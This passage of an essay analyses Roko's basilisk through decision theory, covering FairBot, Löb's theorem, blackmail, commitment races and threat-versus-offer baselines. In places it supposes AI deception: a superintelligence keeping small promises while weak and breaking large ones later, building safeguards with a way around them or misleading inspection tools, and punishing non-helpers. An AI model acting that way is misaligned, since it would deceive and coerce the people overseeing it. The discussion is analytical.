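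The reply works better for an AI that judges policies across many possible worlds. If it wants paperclips in all of them, it will nearly always want more of those worlds to contain a paperclip maximiser. The same is true of staples, human happiness, or almost anything else an AI could produce more of than people would without it. Some people who worry about the basilisk expect a superintelligence to want to exist in as large a share of possible worlds as it can, and they may well be right about an AI of this kind. But instrumental convergence only describes what an AI would want in other possible worlds if it already cared about them, and doesn't make it care about them.

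Existing also doesn't serve every goal an agent might have. Russell and his colleagues have studied machines that are unsure what people want and so let people switch them off, assuming that people know best. Such a machine would have little reason to wish that people had hurried to switch it on. A benevolent AI that thought its makers had taken an unacceptable risk might even wish they had waited.

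### Which AIs people end up building

Another defence of a large V is based on selection. People who expect to gain from an AI are more likely to help build it, so over time the AIs that exist should tend to be ones that reward their helpers, much as living animals tend to descend from ones that looked after their young.

Imagine 200 AI designs, half of which would reward early donors. Donors can tell which ones would and prefer them, so developers complete 30 of those and only 10 of the others. Three-quarters of the finished AIs would then reward their donors. If the woman knew all this, she could be fairly confident that the AI would reward her, and her reasoning would be entirely causal.

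But this does not give any of the AIs a reason to pay. The 30 would pay because their developers designed them that way. The other 10 could learn from the same figures that AIs like them are rarer, but that would give them no reason to change.

A defender of policy-based theories would say that an AI deciding whether to carry out a reward or punishment is also settling which kind of AI it is, and so how likely people were to build it. If the AI accepts this, selection gives it a reason to follow through, as long as it prefers worlds where people build it to worlds where they don't. Premise 2 assumed that preference, so selection cannot also be the evidence for it. An AI that considers only future outcomes could agree that following through is correlated with a higher chance of having been built, and still not care about that chance.

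Selection also needs multiple cases to act on. Natural selection acts on many individuals over many generations, but people may build only one superintelligence powerful enough to carry out these rewards or punishments. Its developers would then have no earlier examples to learn from, and they might choose its design for reasons unrelated to donors.

Penalties are even less likely to spread in this way. A company could attract investors by promising rewards, but one that planned to penalise everyone who had not contributed would face protests and probably a lawsuit. People might still support the second company if they feared that others would build its AI without them. That fear makes sense only if they expect those others to settle on an AI that penalises non-contributors, even though nearly everyone, including most contributors, would prefer almost any other kind. It would be harder to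 get the whole field to agree on that design than on a different one.

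## Could people who anticipate it know what it would do?

Even if a superintelligence chooses by policy and gained a great deal from arriving when it did, it has no instrumental reason to repay the woman her $1,000 unless her expectation of repayment depended on what it would really do. This is the third premise, and the worked example assumed a value of 0.5 for tracking, the measure of this dependence. But the woman was thinking about an AI that nobody had designed yet, and it is hard to see how she could have told an AI that would repay her from one that wouldn't.

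### Pretending is cheaper

Yudkowsky's fullest reply to Roko, a 2014 Reddit comment that LessWrong quotes at length, rests on this difficulty. The agent benefits from what people believe, and following through only makes it worse off. It therefore does best if people expect it to follow through and it then does nothing. The table shows this with the figures from the worked example. If people fully expect the agent to follow through, it arrives two days earlier, and each day is worth 1,000 units. If it then treats 50 people as they expected, it loses 100 units.

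| What people expect | Agent follows through | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-through | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Nothing | −100 | 0 |

Whatever people expect, the agent is 100 better off doing nothing. It has a reason to follow through only if people would have expected nothing from an agent that was going to do nothing. In that case, it gets 1,900 by following through and 0 by doing nothing.

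Yudkowsky compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player would most like to betray an opponent who cooperates because he thinks "she will cooperate if and only if I do". A player who wants to rule out being betrayed this way needs to know the other extremely well. Yudkowsky thought two AIs might manage it if they knew each other well enough and badly wanted to cooperate. But he wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to give a future AI a motive to carry out a threat against them, even if they tried, and he asked why anyone would try.

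That last question is a weaker objection to rewards. A donor who hopes for repayment would be glad to make the promise credible, whereas nobody wants to do that for a threat against herself. The objection in the donor's case depends only on whether she is able to make the promise credible.

"Pretending" is a loose word here, because an AI that does not exist cannot pretend anything. Instead, people write posts and articles that persuade others. An AI that would never reward or punish anyone benefits from that writing just as much as one that would.

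Suppose anticipators put the chance of follow-through at 41 per cent for an agent that would do it and at 40 per cent for one that would not. Tracking is then 0.01, and the left side of the follow-through condition is

0.01 × 2 × 1,000 = 20

against a cost of 100. The agent that follows through arrives 0.82 days sooner, gains 820 and is left with 720 after paying. The one that does nothing arrives 0.8 days sooner and keeps all 800. People in this example take the prospect quite seriously, and either agent benefits from that, but only a fortieth of the benefit depends on following through.

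Yudkowsky added that he knew of other obstacles, which he would not describe in case somebody found a way around them. Readers can't evaluate arguments they haven't seen, so the published one has to be judged on its own.

### A program that can check

Computer programs can have very strong knowledge of one another in an exact form. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes work from 2014 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers wrote programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each program could read the other's source code before choosing.

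A cautious program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a single changed character in the other program would prevent cooperation. It might instead run the other program to see what it does. If both programs do this, each run of one starts a new run of the other, and neither ever finishes.

The researchers' program FairBot reads the other program's code and searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If FairBot finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

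It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. The first cooperates if it can prove that the second does, and the second cooperates if it can prove that the first does. They might both cooperate or both defect, and either result looks consistent. A surprising fact about logic, Löb's theorem, settles the matter. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. The argument then runs as follows:

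1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of S, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates. Each would therefore cooperate, and S would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The two programs cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages, because the proof depends only on what the programs do. Real programs can't search forever for a proof, but they still cooperate if they search for long enough.

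The table shows how FairBot treats several other programs, with the same sums of money as before.

| Other program | FairBot's choice | FairBot gets | Other program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another FairBot | Cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always defects | Defects | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Would cooperate, but its code is too tangled for a proof | Defects | $1,001,000 | $0 |

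No program does better against FairBot than one that provably cooperates. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by switching to a different program.

A donor with FairBot's abilities would fully expect repayment from an AI that provably repaid her, and none from an AI that provably didn't. Her tracking would be 1, and she could make her gift depend on what she found. To get the gift, an AI would then have to be one that repaid her, and she would have to be able to see that it was. The last row of the table shows that an AI's intention to repay is not enough if she can't read its code.

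### Why people cannot check a superintelligence

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes a hypothetical laboratory with a young AI that it can still shut down. A reckless developer is two months from building another AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from a deal in which people let the AI grow and it later gives them a good future. The AI might be able to bind itself to this deal, but the laboratory cannot tell an AI that has done so from one that is lying or is mistaken about what it will become.

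The AI could offer people tools for inspecting how it works. Tools from an AI that is not yet very intelligent may be wrong about how it will think later, and a very intelligent AI may have designed them to mislead. An offer to help build safeguards has the same weakness, because an AI able to build strong safeguards could also leave itself a way around them.

According to the essay, a realistic AI would probably keep its deals with anyone who could predict whether it would keep them. Such an AI would be like a car salesman who is honest with mechanics but sells broken cars to everyone else. People dealing with a superintelligence are like the other customers, because they can't tell whether it will be honest with them. They could tell only if they learned to examine an AI early in its development and work out how the mature version would choose.

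The woman is worse off than the laboratory, which at least has an AI to examine, because there was no code to read when she gave her $1,000. She could not have learned much from the conduct of earlier AIs either, because an AI that would break a large promise once it was powerful has a good reason to keep small ones while it is weak. These reasons for doubting the AI's promises apply equally to its threats. Reading about Roko's argument does not give a person any of the missing knowledge.

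The difficulty may not be permanent. Researchers can already work out some of what goes on inside AI models, and they may get much better at it. If they could one day show how a particular AI would turn out, people who acted after that might satisfy the third premise. But Soares points out that anyone who understood AIs that well would have little need of a bargain, because they could probably build an AI that treated people well without one.

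### Policy-based reasoning is not generosity

Soares argues that some people misunderstand policy-based theories. They hope that a superintelligence with alien goals would leave humanity a few stars, because agents that follow these theories cooperate with one another. In his example, a relative of Newcomb's predictor puts the million in the box whatever she expects the agent to do. An agent that follows functional decision theory then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. It takes one box in the original problem only because the million depends on its doing so. It would also defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move does not depend on its own.

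An AI may have no reason to reward a developer who launched it after a careful guess. Suppose she studies a paperclip maximiser and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will give people half the universe. She launches it because the average, a quarter of the universe, seems better than she can expect from a rival's AI. But she would have launched any AI that looked the same to her, including those that would give people nothing. After launch, the maximiser can see that keeping its side of the bargain would mean giving up half its paperclips and would not have made its launch any more likely.

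The woman may have reasoned the same way. Perhaps she thought there was a one in 100 chance that the AI would repay her a million dollars, which made $1,000 a good bet. If her estimate would have been the same whatever the AI was going to do, then by Soares's argument the AI owes her nothing, even if it follows exactly the decision theory she hoped for.

Soares allows one exception. An agent may have reason to cooperate with a rock if it also expects to meet others that care how it treats rocks. Suppose one opponent in ten is a rock, and the other nine cooperate only with agents that cooperate with both them and rocks. An agent that cooperates with everyone gets $1,000,000 each time. One that defects against rocks gets $1,001,000 when it meets a rock but only $1,000 otherwise, an average of $101,000. So an AI might treat trusting people well to win the cooperation of others who care how it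 treats those people.

He doubts that enough agents like that exist to make up for the loss of half the universe. The AI would give up far less by repaying a few donors, so the exception is more believable in the woman's case. But a superintelligence from elsewhere might be able to read the AI's mind well enough to see that it keeps its commitments to anyone who can check. That superintelligence would then have little to fear from how the AI treats people who can't check, and little reason to insist that the AI repay them.

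### Would a rough model be enough?

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023) offers answers to readers made anxious by Roko's argument. It quotes Yudkowsky's objection and adds that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI would require modelling it in great detail, and that "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count." Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying.

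One reader asked why the knowledge had to be so strong. If following through made people even slightly more likely to cooperate, the reader suggested, it might be worth the resources to an AI that cared enough about existing. A LessWrong user called Horosphere took a similar view in a post of 26 April 2026, a few months after asking the site's users for a very strong counterargument and, in Horosphere's opinion, not receiving one. Horosphere argued that most of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on this decision, and that the considerations that do are simple enough for a person to understand, so a person's simple model might include everything that matters.

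The arithmetic supports this reply up to a point. In the worked example, an agent that valued a day at a million units needed very little tracking. An AI that cared about the whole future could value a day, or a slightly better chance of existing, far more than that, and so could have a reason to follow through even if tracking were much lower. The fact that people know very little about superintelligence is therefore not enough to dismiss the argument.

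Soares nevertheless seems to think the chance could be as low as anyone likes. According to a participant in a later discussion, someone once asked him if he really meant that an AI could push it below one in 10²⁴, and he said yes. That is a remarkably confident answer, but tracking might be exactly zero rather than very small. Suppose the woman formed her expectation entirely from articles, and the articles would have been the same whatever kind of AI was coming. Then she would have expected just as much from an AI that was going to keep her money, so the AI would have no reason to repay her, however large the stakes.

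A person who anticipated the AI could not have observed it, because it did not exist yet. Her expectation could have depended on what it would do only through her reasoning. For that, she would have to have worked through some of the same considerations as the AI and reached her conclusion partly because it was correct.

People can sometimes predict what a mind much better than their own would do. One participant in the LessWrong discussions pointed out that a weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves, but can be fairly sure that it would give up a pawn rather than a queen. Perhaps it is just as easy to predict that a superintelligence would reward people if it gained from doing so.

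But chess has known rules, and players have millions of games to learn from. Nobody has watched a superintelligence decide whether to reward someone for past help. The theory is also disputed. After years of thought, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with MacAskill and Schwarz about how a rational agent should act in this kind of case. If the question divides experts, an ordinary donor's answer probably depends more on her temperament and what she happened to read than on the logic of the problem, and she might well have given the same answer if the logic had supported the opposite one.

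A short model of the AI's reasoning can also leave out a later step. The AI could follow the woman's argument, see why it convinced her, and then notice that it would have convinced her whatever the AI did. That would remove the AI's reason to carry out the reward or punishment. Horosphere's post considers an AI that runs through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. The post answers that if the AI could rightly set the argument aside, the person must have been wrong to think it sound. This seems correct, but the woman has no way to rule out that she has made this mistake.

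Her case, like that of the two FairBots, has two consistent outcomes. Either the AI repays her and she foresees it, or it keeps the money and she foresees that. Löb's theorem settles which outcome the FairBots reach, because each has the other's exact code. The woman has no exact statement of how the AI chooses, so she has nothing to apply a theorem to.

Tracking could even be negative, for example if the woman most trusts the AIs that talk most about honour, and those AIs are the least likely to repay anyone. With tracking at −0.0001 and a day worth a million units, the AI would give up 100 units by following through and lose a further 200. So a very small amount of tracking could give an AI a reason to follow through only if the AI knew that people's guesses leaned in the right direction, and nobody has shown that they do.

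### Which AI, and what would it want?

The woman also doesn't know which superintelligence people will build. Critics of Pascal's wager similarly argue that, instead of the God Pascal had in mind, there might be one who rewards honest doubters, or one who resents people who believe only for the sake of a reward. The wager gives no reason to try to please one of these gods rather than another.

Philosophers call a related puzzle Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed man asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward him with an enormously long and happy life. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But however small the chance that he isn't, the man can promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A common reply is that the man might have magic powers and be malevolent, in which case trusting him could be disastrous.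 If that is about as likely as his keeping the promise, the two possibilities cancel out.

Superintelligences might differ from one another as much as gods do. One might reward people who hurried its development, another might reward those who urged caution, and a third might shun anyone who had tried to win its favour. In the discussion that Horosphere started, another user imagined two possible AIs that hated each other and would each penalise people for helping the other.

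Uncertainty of this kind lowers tracking even for someone who knows a great deal. Suppose people might build any one of 100 AIs, and the woman thinks they are all equally likely. She knows how many of them would repay her, but not which. If 40 would, she puts her chance of repayment at 40 per cent. If one more would, she puts it at 41 per cent. A single AI's choice therefore changes her expectation by one percentage point, so tracking is 0.01. At the base values, an AI that followed through would gain 20 and lose 100.

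A defender can answer that the AIs do not choose independently. Two exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma choose alike, and if many of the 100 AIs reasoned alike, each could treat its own decision as determining what all of them do. Only six would need to reason this way to raise tracking to 0.06, which is enough at the base values. Horosphere's post claimed more broadly that AIs with very different goals would all want people to build them and could therefore behave almost as a single agent.

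This is a good reply to the simple version of the many-gods objection, but it assumes the woman knows how many AIs would repay her. If half the AIs reasoned alike, and her estimate reflected only a hundredth of any change in what they would do, tracking would be 0.005 and the gain would be 10.

The interest that the AIs share is also weak. If people will build only one superintelligence, making a particular AI more likely makes the others less likely, so the AIs are like candidates for the same job, who all want to be hired but are competing with each other. In the LessWrong discussion, Horosphere suggested that an AI might regard a slightly altered version of itself as the same being. The other user replied that if people could make only slight alterations, the AI would have little reason to reward or penalise them. Horosphere thought it might still care about tiny differences in its chances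 of being built, and the other user pointed out that any AI whose chances were reduced would care about them too.

Many of the AIs could share a wish to be built early. A gift that sped up the whole field would serve that wish, whichever of them was built.

### Do opposed demands cancel?

The many-gods objection does not show that the possibilities cancel out, although people who use it often say they do and conclude that the woman may as well ignore them all. Being unable to say which possibility is more likely is different from knowing that they are equally likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of an AI that would reward her gift and a 1 per cent chance of one that would penalise it by an equal amount. She should then expect to gain by giving if the reward is large enough.

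A superintelligence is also easier to take seriously than Pascal's mugger, because companies are openly trying to build one and it would arise on Earth, where it could look up what particular people had done. One LessWrong user argued that the chance of meeting any given AI was less than one in 10¹⁰⁰, because there are so many conceivable minds. But most of those minds have no prospect of existing here, so the woman learns very little from counting them.

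Some demands are more obvious than others. It is easier to think of an AI that wants help than of one that penalises its helpers, and far more people have heard of Roko's version than of any rival. When Schelling asked people where they would meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. Perhaps people and a future AI could similarly settle on the best-known demand without communicating.

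The comparison with two people trying to meet in New York fails because both of them want to meet, so each gains by going to the station where the other expects them. The AI gains by doing what people expected only if they would have expected something else from an AI that was going to act differently. Roko's version is famous, which may affect how many people respond to it, but it would be just as famous if no AI were ever going to follow through.

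The argument about superintelligence can fail even if the demands do not cancel out. The woman may think one AI is three times as likely as another, but her opinion gives neither AI a reason to act unless that opinion depends on what they would do. Without that reason, she has to justify her 3 per cent in some other way, such as by an AI's gratitude or a goal its developers gave it.

The estimates people give seem to be based on little evidence. In the discussion that Horosphere started, one participant thought that complying would change the chance of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000. Another put the chance of the feared outcome at about one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. These figures differ by a factor of roughly ten million. The participants were not estimating quite the same thing, but the gap would probably be smaller if either had good access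 to the facts.

### Acausal normalcy

Most of these examples involve one AI and the people who thought about it, which Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, believes is the wrong picture. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* defines acausal trade as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate and have no direct evidence that the other exists. In many stories about such trade, each side runs a detailed simulation of the other. Critch objects, in a passage quoted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, that short arguments or proofs would take much less computation, as they do for FairBot.

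Critch also thinks that trading with one distant partner at a time would be inefficient. It would be better to work out what many civilisations would value and provide that, since they might all reward it. The civilisations could agree on norms as well as trades, and refuse to deal with anyone who ignored those norms. He calls the result "acausal normalcy". "Normal" here means both what most agents do and what they think everyone should do, because each tends to become the other.

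Critch uses Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem, to show how people could adopt such a norm without first knowing that everyone else had. Let S be the statement "everyone keeps this norm", and suppose everyone will keep it once there is a proof that if S is provable, then S is true. A proof of S would also prove this conditional, so everyone would keep the norm and S would be true. This reasoning itself proves the conditional, so everyone does keep the norm. The argument takes six lines in symbols and does not require anyone to simulate anyone else.

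Critch compares this to moral philosophy, where people ask which principles everyone could accept on reflection. His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home. A civilisation might similarly be expected to ask before interfering with another. If he is right, an AI thinking about penalising the woman's neighbour would have to consider both what it might gain from him and how a wide society of other agents regarded the practice. Many of those agents might worry about meeting something stronger than themselves.

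Horosphere replied that norms of this kind might protect only those able to help make them. Just as people bargain with one another and leave animals out, superintelligences might leave people out. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that people in such a society would be like a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not. Critch himself says that the norms are not laws of physics. He strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them, and he does not offer them as a solution to AI safety.

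His emphasis on short proofs also weakens Raemon's point about planet-sized brains, since a person might be able to follow a proof without being able to simulate an AI. But a proof about what a particular AI will do needs accurate premises about that AI. The woman had none, though two superintelligences might have them about each other. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that people and AIs probably could not influence each other in this way, but worried about what AIs might do to one another once they existed and ignorance no longer prevented such influence.

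A norm that many kinds of agent could find by simple reasoning would be easier for the woman to predict than the private policy of a single AI, so acausal normalcy might give her slightly better grounds for expecting decent treatment. But a norm about boundaries would protect her neighbour, who bought a kitchen, as much as it protected her, and it would not entitle her to get her $1,000 back.

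## Refusing threats and accepting offers

The woman's neighbour had thought about the superintelligence and still spent his $1,000 on a kitchen. Suppose he would have done so even if certain of a penalty. Then no threat could have made him help, and an AI that wanted help would have gained nothing by threatening him. The argument's first premise is that people's actions depend on how they expect the agent to treat them, and people have some control over whether their own actions do.

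### What refusal does to the agent's sums

In the worked example, full expectation of a penalty brought the AI forward by two days, and the AI then had 50 people to penalise. It gained 1,000 units at a cost of 100. Now suppose most people who foresee the AI ignore threats of this kind. The effect falls to 0.05 days and the number of people to penalise rises to 100. The condition for following through becomes

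0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 > 100 × 2

which is false, because 25 is less than 200. An AI that penalised all 100 people would be 175 units worse off than one that left them alone. Each person who refuses reduces the help that the threat brings in and also adds someone to the list of people to penalise. Refusal therefore weakens the first premise and, through it, the fifth, which says that the gain exceeds the cost.

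But refusal works only if nearly everyone refuses. Suppose 100 people foresee the AI, and each person the threat persuades to help brings its arrival forward by 0.04 days, so that 50 helpers account for the original two days. If ten people help, the AI gains 200 units and loses 180 by penalising the other 90, so the penalties are still just worthwhile. If nine help, it gains 180 and loses 182. If the AI valued a day at a million units, one person giving in would be enough to make the penalties worthwhile. Refusal is therefore a weaker defence the more the AI has at stake. These sums also assume tracking of 0.5. If tracking is zero, the AI has no reason to penalise anyone, however many people give in.

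A person who refuses to give in to threats can't make other people refuse too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that a sensible citizen does not ignore the threat of prison, because the state punishes lawbreakers partly to deter everyone else. An AI that applied one rule to everybody could have the same reason to punish the neighbour, even though the threat would never have changed what he did. It would have no such reason if it decided about each person separately and could tell that he would have bought the kitchen anyway.

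### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusal with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it online unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The agent then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

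A causal decision theorist pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer ran the program because she knew he would pay. Beforehand, he would have paid someone to bind him to refuse.

Under functional decision theory, the agent compares the two policies as a whole and should refuse to pay. If her policy is to pay, the letter comes and she loses $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, the blackmailer never runs the program, so no letter arrives and she loses nothing.

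The policy is harder to accept when the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the agents who would refuse. Refusing then costs, on average,

0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

and paying costs $1,000 every time. Under the theory, the agent still refuses, even when the letter is in her hand and refusing will cost her a million dollars. The break-even point is an error rate of 0.1 per cent. At 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the agent should pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011 per cent here, apparently by mistake, since at that rate refusing would cost only $110.) So functional decision theory doesn't recommend refusing in every case. It recommends refusing if people who refuse seldom receive threats.

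Anyone who agrees with MacAskill about the bomb will think that she should pay once the letter has come.

The blackmailer in this case fails against an agent with a known policy of refusal, even though she has major advantages that a superintelligence would lack. Her program carries out the threat automatically, so she never has to decide whether to follow through, and the agent knows exactly what the program will do.

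In the 2014 *Slate* article, which LessWrong quotes, David Auerbach suggested that the people at risk from Roko's AI were those committed to timeless decision theory, because the AI would see that blackmail worked on them. The mechanical blackmail case suggests the opposite, since an agent who follows a policy-based theory is a poor target, while a causal decision theorist pays. Alice didn't need an unusual theory either to leave money for Bob after reading his code, because she only had to believe that he would follow through.

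Yudkowsky had stated the rule in his angry 2010 reply to Roko, describing an "obvious equilibrium" in which "you engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail." He added that people should leave any trades worth making to a future friendly AI. He thought that AI would probably also cancel out whatever a real blackmailer had gained from people who gave in, so nobody would have a motive to blackmail them. He did not explain how it would do this.

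*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a later argument of his for treating trades and threats differently. A rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, because it can always behave like one. Threatening a rock is pointless, and so is offering it a trade. An agent therefore gains from being able to respond to good offers, but not from being able to respond to threats.

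### Who commits first?

A threatener could also make itself unable to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one of them visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who look only at expected consequences, and don't care how they came to face a choice, will threaten anyone who might give in and will give in to any credible threat. When two such agents meet, each therefore wants to commit itself before the other does.

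Being able to commit is not always an advantage. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. He notes that this could have gone very badly if she had been able to bind herself to carry out the threat. An AI might be able to bind itself by altering its own code.

He also describes how two policies of refusing threats could lead to disaster. Two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different standards for dividing things fairly. When they meet many years later, one makes a request it considers reasonable, the other regards it as bullying, and neither can back down.

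A participant in the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* argues that the threatener and the target face essentially the same decision. Each wants to be the one whose behaviour is fixed, because a target who will always refuse gives the threatener a reason not to threaten, and a threatener who will always punish refusal gives the target a reason to give in. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, says that choosing policies in advance does not remove the incentive to fix one's behaviour. It lets agents make commitments that allow for different circumstances, but each still gains by making its own decisions depend less on the other's. If both do this, they may make incompatible demands.

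Letting the two sides read each other's code does not determine which outcome they reach. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cites a theorem that Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 about games between programs that can read each other's code. It shows that any possible outcome can be stable as long as each player gets more than the other could limit it to.

The theorem allows very different results in Schelling's threat game and gives no reason to expect one over another. With the payoffs used earlier, the first player gets 0 if she complies, and the second gets 0 if he lets a refusal go, so neither can force the other below 0. Suppose her program complies nine times in ten if his program lets the remaining refusals go, and otherwise always refuses. His program lets those refusals go if hers is the one just described, and otherwise punishes every refusal. She then averages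 0.1 and he averages 0.9, and either player would get 0 at best by submitting a different program. A pair of programs in which she complies only one time in ten is just as stable, but gives her an average of 0.9 and him 0.1.

Kokotajlo explains that who commits "first" in this race depends on what each side knew about the other when it committed itself, not on clock time. People therefore don't automatically win against a superintelligence by acting decades before it exists. If the neighbour had worked out exactly what the AI would do before deciding about the kitchen, the AI's commitment would have come first in this sense. He had no way of working it out, so no commitment of the AI's could have influenced his decision. The race is a more serious worry for AIs that can inspect one another, which are Kokotajlo's main concern, but he says he isn't certain that it is a big problem even for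 them.

### Turning down an unfair split

*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a response to people who commit themselves to unfair demands. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder. They divide it that way if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if she refuses. They play only once.

A responder who follows causal decision theory accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers her $1. A proposer who follows causal decision theory offers $9 to a responder known to refuse anything less. If both choose by policy, they seem to be back in a commitment race.

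Yudkowsky suggests that the responder should always accept what she considers fair, say $5, and should accept less only some of the time. If the offer is q dollars, one formula for the chance that she accepts is

(5 ÷ (10 − q))^1.01

If the proposer demands $6 for himself and offers her $4, she accepts slightly less than five times in six. He then averages just under $5, which is less than he would get from offering an even split. The table compares this rule with how people behaved in experiments that Yudkowsky cites.

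| Offer to responder | Chance of acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average | Share of people who accepted | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

The rule makes greed unprofitable without punishing it much. The punishment should be mild because the players might honestly disagree about what is fair. If a responder refused everything below $5, and a proposer offered $4.99 because he thought it was fair, both would get nothing. Kokotajlo's two AIs would usually reach a deal if they followed a rule like this, because their ideas of fairness were close. People in the experiments were much harsher on low offers than the rule requires, which suggests that many of them are naturally willing to lose some money to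 refuse a bad deal.

The same method works for threats. In Schelling's game, the threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses 4 if he punishes her. If she complies with probability q and he punishes every refusal, he averages

q − 4 × (1 − q) = 5q − 4

This is above zero only if q is more than 0.8, so she can give in slightly less than four times in five without giving anyone an incentive to threaten her. If she meets someone who has already committed himself, she suffers the punishment about one time in five, whereas someone who always refused would suffer it every time.

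To use this rule, she needs to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. People who think about a future superintelligence don't know this. For someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends simply not giving in.

The method has gaps. One participant in the discussion observes that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her, even though its path doesn't depend on how she responds. A threatener might therefore try to appear equally unaffected by her response. Another participant answers that she should swerve for natural boulders but not for one that somebody set rolling to make her swerve, which is sensible if she can tell them apart. Repeated offers also cause trouble. Suppose a proposer first demands $9, which the responder accepts half the time, and offers an even split whenever she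 refuses. He averages $7, compared with the $5 he would get from an even split at the start.

Yudkowsky offers the rule as an informal suggestion and says that nobody had derived a solution from scratch in any plausible system. In 2010 he had said that his rule about trades and blackmail still needed a formal proof. In the later discussion, someone asked whether anyone could derive these results mathematically, and a participant recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem at a party about a year before. DiGiovanni thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but that people who consider the question settled are overconfident. So policy-based agents would plausibly be hard to blackmail, but nobody in this debate has shown that they would be immune.

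AI developers also don't have to build agents that refuse threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) is about AI models that act for a user who might be threatened. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an agent comes to care about, so that threateners will target it instead of something important. Under the paper's default instructions, the model should ignore bluffs and threats that would do little harm, but "ALWAYS give in to highly effective threats", so a threatener who read the instructions would know what kind of threat to make.

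### Threats, offers and the baseline

A rule of refusing threats and accepting offers is useful only to people who can tell them apart. Nozick's test compares a proposal with the normal and expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what one would predict or what morality requires, and these can differ.

Consider an AI that gives everyone a good life except those who foresaw it and didn't help. Suppose a life is worth 40 without the AI and 100 with its help, and the AI leaves the neighbour at 40.

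| Point of comparison | What the neighbour would have had | Leaving him at 40 is |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does not exist (Frankfurt's test) | 40 | Part of an offer to helpers |
| The AI treats him as it treats nearly everyone else | 100 | A threat |
| The AI treats him as it ought to, if it ought to help everyone | 100 | A threat |
| The AI cannot influence anyone, and is benevolent | 100 | A threat |
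| The AI cannot influence anyone, and is indifferent to people | 40 | Part of an offer to helpers |

The last two rows compare what the AI does with what it would have done if it had no hope of influencing anyone. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* gives a reason to prefer this kind of comparison. When two sides bargain, the result often depends on what each will do if the talks fail. If one side plans to do something harmful only because it knows the other will give in, the other has good reason not to accept that plan as the starting point for bargaining.

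By this test, the same treatment can be a threat from one AI and an offer from another. A benevolent AI would have helped the neighbour anyway. Leaving him out is a threat because it goes against the AI's goals and serves only to influence people. An indifferent AI would have helped nobody, so it is making an offer when it gives up resources to reward those who helped it.

This comparison is also the most useful one for deciding what to refuse, because refusal can only discourage actions that an agent takes to influence someone. A participant in the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank would want its money back even if the prospect of repossession made no one pay, so an owner who "refuses the threat" just loses the house. Similarly, if an AI would have left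 the neighbour out for reasons unrelated to influencing him, his refusal would not change its decision.

The test is difficult to apply to an AI that nobody has built, because it depends on what that AI would have done in other circumstances. An AI might also be able to change the test's result by rewriting its goals. If it made itself stop caring about people who hadn't helped, leaving them out would no longer go against its goals. One could reply, as with the boulder, that an AI that changed itself to influence people is still threatening them. But the neighbour would have no way of knowing why the AI had those goals.

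### Why rewards survive refusal better

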